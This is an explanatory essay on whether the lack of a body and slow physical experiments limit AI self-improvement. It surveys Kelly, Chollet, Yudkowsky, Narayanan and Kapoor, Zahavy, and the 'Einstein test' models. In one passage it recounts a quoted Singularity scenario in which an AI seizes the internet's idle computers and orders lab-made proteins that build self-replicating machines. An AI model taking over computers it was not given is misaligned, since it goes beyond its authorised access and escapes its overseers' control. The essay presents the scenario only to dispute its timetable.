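# Embodiment and physical experimentation as limits on AI self-improvement

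## Self-improvement, experiments and what counts as a body

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that some AI companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into the making of a model, while others reserve it for systems that improve themselves without people. In the looser sense, it is already happening. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision.

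The AI systems doing this work run in data centres, and most have no robot arms, cameras or laboratory of their own. How much that matters depends on how much of research requires physical experiments rather than thinking alone. Embodiment here means having sensors that detect the physical world and actuators that change it. An actuator turns a signal into motion or force, like the motor in a robot's joint.

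### From Good's definition to the steps of research

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought somebody would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century.

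The argument relies on design, but someone still has to test a design and, if it is for hardware, build it. Good recognized this. He expected the machine's makers to reach the right design by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment, with the share of speculation highest at the start. He also wanted the machine's neural network properly connected to a "sensorium and motorium", its input and output. He thought the machine would be easier to teach if it were something of a robot, because a robot's actions are concrete.

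Research can be described as a cycle of generating an idea, testing it, and refining it based on the result. For an AI system without a body, fields differ mostly in the testing step.

One proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers starts by multiplying together all the primes on any finite list and adding one. The resulting number leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must be missing from the list, and no finite list is complete. Checking this proof requires no experiment, only confirming that each line follows from the lines before it, which a computer can do if the proof is written in a language built for the purpose, such as Lean. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) holds that a thinker that had never had any senses could in principle prove this theorem.

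Nobody can deduce on paper whether a change to a training algorithm will help. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs on its own, to improve the training of a small language model. The agent could alter one file and had one number to improve, and every run had a fixed time limit. It ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster. These were computational experiments, carried out wholly on computers. They were not quite self-improvement, because the agent was tuning a model much smaller than itself.

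Karpathy concluded from the exercise that a swarm of agents can do this kind of research on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, either directly or through a proxy such as the performance of a smaller network.

Battery research shows what happens when measurements are slow to obtain. *Active learning accelerates electrolyte solvent screening for anode-free lithium metal batteries* (Ma, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for better electrolytes, the substances that carry ions between a battery's electrodes. Anode-free lithium metal batteries store a lot of energy for their size but wear out too soon, and chemists had been choosing electrolytes for them mainly by trial and error. The team began with 58 measurements from its own laboratory and a list of a million candidates. A statistical model predicted which candidates were promising, the team tested those in real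 cells and measured how much capacity the cells kept, and the results went back into the model to improve its next predictions. Dailing reports that the search found four new solvents that rival the best existing ones, and quotes Kumar as explaining that the team had so little data at the start because each experiment can take weeks or months. These tests are physical experiments, meaning that their results depend on doing something to matter and measuring what happens. Software can rank a million liquids quickly, but somebody still has to charge a new cell repeatedly to find out how well it holds up.

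### Three claims about bodies

People who say AI needs a body may mean that it needs a body to have good ideas, sensors to get data, or actuators to run tests and build things. Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models can't make the leap to new scientific ideas because nothing in them ties symbols to physical sensation. He starts from a letter in which Einstein drew discovery as a cycle: a jump from sense experience to a set of axioms, deduction of their consequences, and a check of those consequences against experience. Zahavy grants that a language model could plausibly do the deduction, but not the jump. He proposes adding a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will change. This would supply a simulated sense of the physical world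 without requiring a physical body.

The claim about data would hold even if a bodiless system had excellent ideas, because it concerns the evidence needed to test them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the example of particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

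Actuators are a separate matter again. A camera over a laboratory bench supplies data all day and never mixes an electrolyte.

*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) lists four jobs that philosophers of embodiment assign to the body. On their account, physical feedback on mistaken actions corrects errors, contact with things gives words their content, handling things teaches what causes what, and having similar bodies helps speakers mean the same things by the same words. The claims became tangled because a human scientist's body does all four jobs. Content and shared meaning bear on whether a bodiless system can think up a hypothesis worth testing. Correcting errors and finding causes have more to do with the test itself, and a well-equipped laboratory could do much of that work for a computer.

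Farmer thinks a body may be sufficient for arriving at new ideas without being necessary, since redrawing a problem, in a diagram or in new coordinates, can also expose a structure that nobody had noticed. People with bodies made the diagrams and texts that language models learn from, but Farmer holds that a model doesn't need a body of its own to use them, even if making them required one.

A system can also use a body that is not its own. The "powerful AI" that Amodei imagines has no physical form, but it operates laboratory equipment and robots through a computer, orders materials, and tells people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. It therefore has the sensors and actuators an experiment needs, though some of the actuators are people. In the battery search, the team in Chicago served as the statistical model's body in the same way. For research,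 what a system can measure and move, and how quickly, matters much more than whether the parts belong to one machine.

### Two sources of delay

Research is human-paced where its speed depends on how fast people set up, run, repair and read experiments, as it does when an AI relies on people for physical work. But some delays come from the thing being studied. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay against the idea that a superintelligence could solve everything by thinking, the technology writer Kevin Kelly points out that nobody can speed up the slow metabolism of a cell. Amodei, who expects far more from AI than Kelly does, agrees on this point. Cultures take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies in people often take years. He separately lists delays of human origin, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials.

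It is useful to separate the time people spend working on an experiment from the time its physical processes take, because the total alone doesn't show how much automation could shorten it. Suppose an experiment takes five days to prepare, twenty days for cells to grow and five days to analyse. Machines that did the preparation and analysis ten times faster would cut the total only from 30 days to 21, because the cells would still need twenty days to grow. Now suppose the cells need only two days and people's work takes the other 28. The same machines would cut the total from 30 days to less than five.

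Running a thousand dishes side by side produces more results per month, but each dish still takes twenty days. This helps a great deal when the experiments are independent, but much less when each has to build on the last, as Amodei notes they often must. Even if the pace of a given process is fixed, researchers may be able to switch to a faster one. For example, a better method might show in a dish what once required live animals.

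Computational experiments also take both human time and time to run. Karpathy's agent removed the human part, since nobody had to read the result of one run before the next began. Each training run still took as long as the chips needed to complete it.

### Three feedback loops

AI could improve AI by routes that differ in how much physical material they involve. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops.

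In the software loop, AI develops better training algorithms, better ways to use trained models, artificial training data, and other improvements that don't add computing power. The loop's only physical equipment is chips that already exist, and its typical test is a computational experiment like Karpathy's. If this loop alone sped up AI progress while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

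In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. Davidson and colleagues include all the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their patterns. Engineers can do part of this work on a computer, by drawing and simulating circuits. But a new design has to be manufactured before anyone can measure the chip, and developing a new way of making chips requires physical experiments with materials and machinery.

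The chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chips, is physical at every stage. Besides robots, it needs factories, materials and electricity.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. They measure progress in effective compute, which treats a better algorithm as if it were extra computing power. For software, they compare the 10²⁴ arithmetic operations they attribute to a human lifetime of learning with the 10²⁹ they assumed for a model two generations after GPT-4. That leaves room for five factors of ten. They add another 4 to 12 because the brain is far from the best possible learner, which gives a total of 9 to 17, and they use the midpoint of about 13. For chip technology, they estimate about two factors of ten within current designs and about six near the thermodynamic limit on computing. For chip production, they estimate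 about five using the solar energy that reaches Earth, and nine more using all of the sun's output.

On these figures, software has more room for progress than chip technology and Earth-based chip production combined. The figures come from what the three call a rough research note, and the one for software is a guess based on other guesses. They are also upper limits, so they don't measure how quickly any of the feedback loops would run.

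### What it means to outpace human-led research

AI-led research is faster than human-led research in a field when results arrive sooner if AI systems choose and direct the work than they would if people did. Checking this requires a measure of results, which varies by field. It might be the life of a battery at a given energy density, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of skill, or the number of open problems solved in a year.

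Forecasts about AI research already take this form. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites an estimate by Davidson that AI would most likely condense three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. At least one measurement takes the same form. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they would earlier have risen in two. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that estimate but cautions that a benchmark can include only the kinds of problem that fit on a test. Any rate of progress depends on the measure used, and a poor measure can make progress look faster than it is.

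The rate also has to be given separately for each field. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the prospect of a century of technological progress in just a few years, but that figure averages over all of technology, and fields may progress at very different rates. AI might surpass people in mathematics long before it does in battery chemistry, and in battery chemistry long before it does in the study of ageing, where the process being studied takes decades.

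An AI system can also be highly skilled without speeding up research much, leaving it with what Kelly calls "thoughts but not results". It might reason about electrolytes better than any living chemist, but the field would still move at close to its old speed if every idea had to wait months for a test.

### The three views and what divides them

Kelly argues that the physical world sets the pace of discovery, so even a very intelligent machine has to wait for experiments, as people do. Zahavy raises a different concern, that new ideas depend on some grounding in physical sensation, in which case a language model would struggle to form them even before any experiment began. The opposing view is that AI can improve itself inside a data centre, through the software loop, and leave the slow physical work until far more capable systems exist to direct it.

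Much of the disagreement is about questions people can investigate. How much can a system learn from existing data and simulations? Can it learn to do practical work without practising it? How much faster does a research project go if the thinking becomes a hundred times faster but the physical steps do not? How well do automated laboratories and robots measure and move things now, and how well would they need to? The answers need not all favour the same camp. Amodei, for example, expects physical limits to hold AI back heavily at first, and AI to find more and more ways around them later.

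## The view that the physical world sets the pace of discovery

Kevin Kelly wrote *Thinkism* in reply to people who expected a Singularity by 2045. In a Singularity, self-improving machines drive a burst of progress so fast that nobody today can imagine what follows. In one of their scenarios, which Kelly quotes, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's idle computers and works out how to design artificial proteins, all within hours. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later the proteins arrive by courier. Once mixed, they assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones.

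Kelly agrees that people could build a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one, perhaps long before 2045. He objects to the scenario's timetable, which allows two days for delivery but no time for a batch of proteins that doesn't work. The timetable assumes that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone, an idea Kelly calls "thinkism."

### Kelly's premises

Kelly claims that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, because the literature doesn't contain enough of the right data. He thinks biologists are nowhere near having the data they would need to stop ageing. Biologists plainly do lack data, but Kelly asserts without argument that a far better reader couldn't get much further with the data they already have.

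He then argues that only experiments can supply what is missing. Physicists have to build very large and complex machines to learn what happens to subatomic particles, and even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. An AI also could not come up with working nuclear fusion in a day by studying the record of nuclear fission experiments.

Many of these experiments also take what Kelly calls calendar time, because researchers can't speed up living cells. Kelly expects people to simulate atoms and cells at many times their natural speed. Researchers would still have to check those simulations against real atoms and cells. For example, a simulation might cover a patient's ten years on a new drug in an afternoon, but checking its predictions for the tenth year requires real patients who have taken the drug for ten years.

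Kelly concludes that an AI must be embodied in the world to be useful, and that the world will often set the pace of its innovations. By embodiment he means running experiments, building prototypes and having failures, so an AI that directed a laboratory staffed by people would count as embodied.

Kelly (2017) returned to the argument in *The AI Cargo Cult* and generalised the point about simulation. A model can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. Adding detail slows the model down, and a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body does. That is true, but omissions are often harmless. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without simulating the rocks on the moon. For ageing, nobody yet knows which details a model can safely omit, and finding out takes experiments.

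In the same essay, Kelly applied the argument to intelligence. He saw no evidence that thinking about intelligence is enough to produce a higher level of it, and he expected the inventors of new kinds of mind to also need experiments, data, and trial and error. If he is right, self-improvement faces the same kind of delay as medicine, though the length of the delay could differ because the experiments are very different.

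### Chollet's larger system

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, reached a similar conclusion from a different argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a civilisation's accumulated tools. He doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus would even learn to control the eight limbs, and noted that children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence. On this view, improving only an AI's "brain" is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't increase output if the rest of the line stays the same.

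In the podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". He thinks it typically falls short of an explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example is science, where tools keep getting better, but by his reckoning physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before.

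Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but argues that it may need very little. If an AI could master an octopus's body in three days, the requirement would hardly matter. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed human knowledge of the game in three days.

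AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the claim that a system must always absorb a civilisation's knowledge before it can go further. It is weaker evidence against Kelly's argument. The rules of Go fix the result of every move, so each game a computer plays against itself is a real game of Go and yields perfectly accurate data. Biologists have no comparable way to generate data about ageing on a computer.

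MIRI replies that people work around bottlenecks. The world economy has kept growing for centuries because people found substitutes for the inputs that grew too slowly. That is a fair reply to the claim that bottlenecks always stop growth, but it doesn't help someone who needs the result of a ten-year drug trial and has no substitute for it.

### Limits set by use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They see speed limits at each of four successive stages: invention of new AI methods, innovation (building products that use those methods), adoption (people starting to use the products), and diffusion (use spreading as organisations and laws adjust).

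Their example of a limit on innovation is the self-driving car. Self-driving cars and game-playing programs improve through the same kind of loop, in which better technology produces better data, which improves the technology. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, generated its data by playing against itself and became better at chess than any human in about three hours. Self-driving cars took over two decades because their data had to come from driving on real roads.

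The software company Epic skipped this slow testing when it built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The model had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. The old records included that information, but it wouldn't be available when a hospital needed a warning.

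Narayanan and Kapoor expect the limits to tighten when AI has to go beyond what people already know. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, and they think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale these up quickly. This limit is softer than Kelly's, because a government could permit more trials but couldn't make cells grow faster.

They discussed self-improvement in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because improving its own design wouldn't let an AI remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They also thought the AI community was nowhere close to self-improvement. That judgement now looks wrong, at least for the looser sense of the term, given how much of Anthropic's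 research Claude was leading a year later.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan applied the same reasoning to biological weapons, arguing that AI may make the information easier to get but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. That month they and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticised Google for withholding the code and the prompt, which ran to many thousands of lines, but counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task with little or no human help. Narayanan goes further in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that AI's abilities in software engineering and AI research are advancing very rapidly.

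### Whether the argument carries over to AI research

Kelly's cases come from medicine and physics, whereas AI research relies mostly on computational experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's work on the first Claude as people writing code and documents on laptops.

Kelly's first two premises carry over well, since AI researchers also lack data that they can get only by experiment.

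The resemblance between AI experiments and physical ones starts to fail when it comes to calendar time. A training run on a small model can take only minutes. A discovery about ageing doesn't make the next group of mice age faster, but advances in AI research can shorten later AI experiments. For example, the changes that Andrej Karpathy's agent found also sped up the training of a larger model, so later experiments on that model could finish sooner.

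Kelly's point that researchers must check whether a simulation is right also applies less to AI than to biology. A reader who commented on the newsletter version of *Thinkism* objected that once scientists have moved enough of the world into a model, experimenting on the model is the thinking. In biology, this objection assumes that the model is right. But an AI system is already a program, so training one is a test of the real thing. Researchers still face a milder form of the problem when they use a small AI model to predict how a large one will behave, because they eventually have to train the large one to be sure.

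Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet includes a thought experiment that separates the physical part of research from the rest. In it, AI researchers think a thousand times faster than they do now and can use computers, but can't run new physics or biology experiments. MIRI guesses that AI might then progress 50 times faster, fitting a year's progress into about a week. The rest of the thousandfold gain would be lost, largely because the computers would be no faster, so a day-long training run would feel to the researchers like nearly three years.

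The figure of 50 is a guess, and it rests on the strong assumption that researchers can greatly reduce the time they spend waiting for training runs. If that waiting takes up a tenth of a project, even infinitely fast thought can only make the project ten times faster. Reaching 50 would require cutting the waiting to 2% of the project's original length. Yudkowsky recognises this and supposes that researchers would switch to smaller, quicker experiments. Small experiments may not be able to answer the important questions, but the limit here is the supply of computing power, which has little to do with bodies or laboratories.

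Chollet's version of the argument therefore holds up better than Kelly's for software, because a bottleneck doesn't have to be physical. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes another possible bottleneck. If AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, so their number could grow very quickly. Progress might then depend on how well a project can be divided among them, since some steps have to wait for others.

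Kelly's own argument still largely holds for hardware such as chips and robots. It also applies to AI that can be judged only in use, like the sepsis tool. A company could keep training better models in its data centre and still not know how they would perform in a hospital.

### Instant change and rapid change

Kelly concludes that a smarter-than-human AI won't bring instant discoveries, whether in its first minute or its first year. He also draws the much stronger conclusion that nobody needs to worry about the Singularity in their lifetime, because it will always be near and never arrive.

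Kelly's premises support the modest conclusion and count heavily against the two-day scenario he set out to refute, but they don't support the strong conclusion. They establish a minimum time for each experiment, but not how many experiments a problem needs or how much time researchers lose between them. Suppose a treatment for ageing requires ten experiments, each lasting two years and depending on the one before. The work would take at least twenty years. But if people would take eighty, because they follow false leads and wait for funding, an AI that avoided those delays would be four times faster. To reach the strong conclusion, Kelly would have to show that human-led research already runs close to its minimum time, and he gives no figures on that. He even expects the opposite, since he hoped in 2008 that AI would significantly accelerate discovery and was certain by 2017 that it would.

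Chollet supplies the missing step by claiming that the environment, not the brain, is now the bottleneck. If that were so, faster thinking would add almost nothing. His evidence is that progress has been steady while resources grew, but this could have other explanations. Yudkowsky, for example, broadly accepts that recent progress has been steady but blames badly run institutions.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the best historical evidence for slow change. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. This is a good reason to expect hospitals and law firms to adopt AI slowly. But an AI company that uses its newest model to develop the next one has far less to reorganise, and it doesn't have to wait for customers. For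 *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, and the university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. In a footnote to their guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

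## The view that new ideas depend on having a body

Kelly allows that an AI could have excellent ideas, but says it would then have to wait for experiments. Other thinkers suspect that a system without senses couldn't even form the right ideas. If they are right, a faster laboratory would not help such a system much.

### From Dreyfus to the embodiment hypothesis

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of this argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers at the time mostly tried to express intelligence as facts and rules. Dreyfus replied that people rely on know-how they can't state as rules, and that they get it from living in the world with a body that has needs and skills. This know-how also lets them see which facts matter in a situation. Without it, a program would need a rule for choosing the relevant facts, then another for when to apply that rule, and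 so on without end.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that AI research should have started with seeing and moving. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could do both, and far less time to get from there to language and expert knowledge. Brooks concluded that seeing and moving were the hard part, and built simple robots that reacted directly to their sensors without a central model of the world.

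Language models count against both arguments. Dreyfus's endless series of rules does not arise, because nobody writes rules for them. The models also acquired expert knowledge without the stage that Brooks thought essential.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every symbol would lead only to more symbols, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant. Harnad proposed tying some basic symbols to the ability to recognise things through the senses. Other symbols could then get their meaning from descriptions that use the basic ones. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

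The developmental psychologist Linda Smith gave the position its modern form, the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that intelligence emerges as an agent senses and acts on its surroundings. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), Smith and Michael Gasser describe babies who have one leg tied by a ribbon to a mobile above the cot. The babies kick at random, notice that the mobile moves, and start kicking on purpose. Without being set a task, they discover by moving that there is something to find out. A scientist has to do the same in a field where nobody has yet posed the right question.

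### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

Zahavy applies this line of thought to general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. He asks whether a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented the theory, and answers that current models could not.

Zahavy relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in the bag are white and these beans came from the bag, then these beans are white. Induction draws a rule from many cases. If every handful from the bag turns out white, then probably all its beans are white. Abduction proposes an explanation for something observed. If there are white beans on the table and a bag of white beans nearby, then perhaps the beans came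 from the bag. Abduction can also propose an entirely new rule to explain a surprising fact, and Zahavy thinks language models can't do this.

In his view they are already good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but neither could have led to general relativity. Deduction works from axioms and can't supply them. Induction needs data that the old theory gets wrong, and physicists had almost none. They had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The one known discrepancy was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun shifts each century by about a hundredth of a degree more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had proposed that the pull of an unseen planet, Vulcan, caused the extra shift.

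A model learns by adjusting itself to reduce its errors, and the errors in Newton's theory were close to zero. Adding a planet to explain the remaining error would also have been a much smaller change than devising a new theory of space and time. Zahavy considers the objection that an AI might have looked for a simpler theory even without errors to correct, and answers that the theories leading to general relativity became more complicated before they became simpler. Einstein's draft theory of 1913 replaced Newton's single equation with ten that had no clear geometric meaning, and a system that valued simplicity might have abandoned the approach at that point.

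The signal was weak, but stronger than Zahavy suggests. Astronomers had looked for Vulcan during several eclipses without finding it. In December 1907 Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's orbit. Anyone could also find a contradiction in physics by reading. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI could plausibly spot contradictions of this kind, much as it finds a bug in a program, but he thinks it still couldn't work out which new axioms should replace the old ones.

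Einstein reached the equivalence principle by imagining physical experiences. In 1907 he realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel any weight. In a related thought experiment, a physicist stands in a closed lift that is accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor accelerates towards them, and from inside they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent. On Zahavy's reading, Einstein could reach this conclusion because he remembered what weight feels like and recognised the same sensation in the imagined lift. This fits what Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, which used visual and sometimes muscular elements.

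Zahavy adds that Einstein also had to come up with the scene. Puzzle tests such as ARC, in which a system works out a hidden rule from a few examples, don't test that step because the puzzle writers have already chosen what to look at.

Much of the later work was more mechanical. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations in 1913 but rejected them, because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Finding the mistake took two years. Zahavy thinks a current model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly avoid the mistake.

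The argument is weakest in the role it gives to sensation. Einstein's imagined fall contained no information that physics books lacked. Newton's equations already imply that a falling person feels weightless, since gravity accelerates every part of the body equally, and a system that had only read the equations could work this out. Einstein's new step was to treat this equal acceleration as a basic principle, when other physicists had treated it as a coincidence. Imagining the fall may well have shown him that it mattered, but how one person made the discovery doesn't rule out other ways of making it.

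### Simulated experience in place of a body

As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a world model that an AI can act on. He contrasts two Google systems. Veo generates video, and it shows an apple falling because unsupported apples usually fall in the footage it learned from. Genie generates scenes that respond to actions. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, an AI would have to cut the lift's cable and see what happened. Zahavy expects later versions of systems like Genie to allow this if their physics is consistent.

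If Zahavy is right, the missing part is a program that simulates this experience, and it could run in the same data centre as the language model. Building it might require a lot of video and other recordings of the physical world, but cameras can supply those without the AI having a body.

A world model may not be enough. Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many orbits of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. When they tested whether it had learned the law of gravity, the model produced a different wrong law for each set of planetary systems.

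Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, also favour world models, but they explain the gap differently. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or devices, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as general relativity. AI has contributed many of the first kind and some of the second, but as of July 2026 they could not name any of the third by AI.

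Shalyt and colleagues think AI lacks the judgement to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. They don't think it lacks creativity, since a system that searches widely enough will produce any number of novel ideas. Physicists who have this judgement rarely write down how they use it, so there is little text for a model to learn it from. Training also pushes language models towards the consensus of a field, whereas Einstein held on to an unusual idea for years. Shalyt and colleagues suggest letting AI systems practise building theories with software that does exact algebra, which can reject an inconsistent proposal before anyone compares it with data. A system could develop its judgement this way without any senses.

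They also point out that physicists have not produced a comparable theory in decades. AI's failure to produce one may therefore be due as much to the state of physics as to AI.

### Models that have never read about relativity

Ordinary language models are trained on text about relativity, so asking one to invent it proves little. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. *Nature* ran a feature on attempts at this kind of "Einstein test", and 张 (2026) summarised the feature in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

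Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Hla asked it to explain observations that had led to quantum theory and relativity.

One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. At one point the model's output suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light arrives in packets. Einstein also tied the energy of each packet to the light's frequency, which explains why faint violet light can free electrons from a metal when bright red light can't. According to 张, the model didn't develop its suggestion further. It failed most of the time, and its output tended to imitate how old texts discuss physics without showing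 an understanding of how the phenomena were related.

Hla's model was very small. Its training took about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, based on roughly six operations per parameter for each token. By the same calculation, OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 700 times as many in 2020. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, more than 2,000 times as many as Hla's model used.

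Other teams have trained larger models on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a collection of historical Polish writing, lists two such models, Ranke-4B and TypewriterLM. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a third, which they believed to be the largest of its kind in April 2026. The training text for *GPT-1905*, a companion to Hla's work, includes Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, one of Einstein's starting points, but not special relativity.

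| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 1900 |
| GPT-1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion | 1905 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913 to 1946, depending on version |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 |

The largest of these can't repeat Hla's test, because by 1930 relativity was in the textbooks. TypewriterLM could attempt general relativity, but the evaluation in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) instead uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to check whether later knowledge has leaked into the model. Leaks are hard to prevent because libraries misdate documents and later editions add notes. For example, talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws.

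Even talkie, whose training took nearly 50 times as much computation as Hla's model, is a weak reasoner by current standards. When Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text some examples of computer programs and asked for new ones, every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best one, the model was given the code for a cipher and worked out that changing a plus sign to a minus would decode it. That is impressive for a system that has never read about digital computers, but developing a new theory of gravity would require far more. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough pre-1931 text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

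The models that reason well about physics learned from text that already contained the answers. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors by the models. After the researchers corrected the tests, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as high as 94%.

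Researchers can instead try to disguise a discovery so that a modern model doesn't recognise it. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite famous discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why a disguise is needed and how it can fail. An OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters chose between two explanations, one of which reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein had reinterpreted Lorentz's equations. It chose correctly in 87% of trials with the usual names, but in only 48% when the researchers replaced them, about the 50% expected from guessing. On relativity, it still scored 100% with the names replaced, because it could recognise the theory from the form of its algebra.

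Much of that drop seems to have happened because the model could no longer recall the history, but perhaps not all of it. Two of the five episodes were made up, so the model couldn't have read about them, yet its score on those also fell, from 83% to 25%. Replacing the names may have removed meanings the model needed for reasoning, as well as clues to the history.

These tests are weak evidence on whether new ideas require a body. A small model would be expected to fail whether or not Zahavy is right, and nobody has compared one with an equally small model that has senses. The tests also don't isolate the step in question. Einstein had published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration by 1911, so a complete library from that year would already contain the idea that Hassabis's model is supposed to need. Hla's text ends before Einstein's idea, but Hla described the lift thought experiment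 to the model. The model therefore failed even though it had been given the scene that Zahavy thinks a bodiless system couldn't invent, which suggests that it was too weak at physics. A success would be much more informative, because Zahavy's claim would be false if a text-only model produced the equivalence principle without leaks or hints.

### New mathematics from systems without bodies

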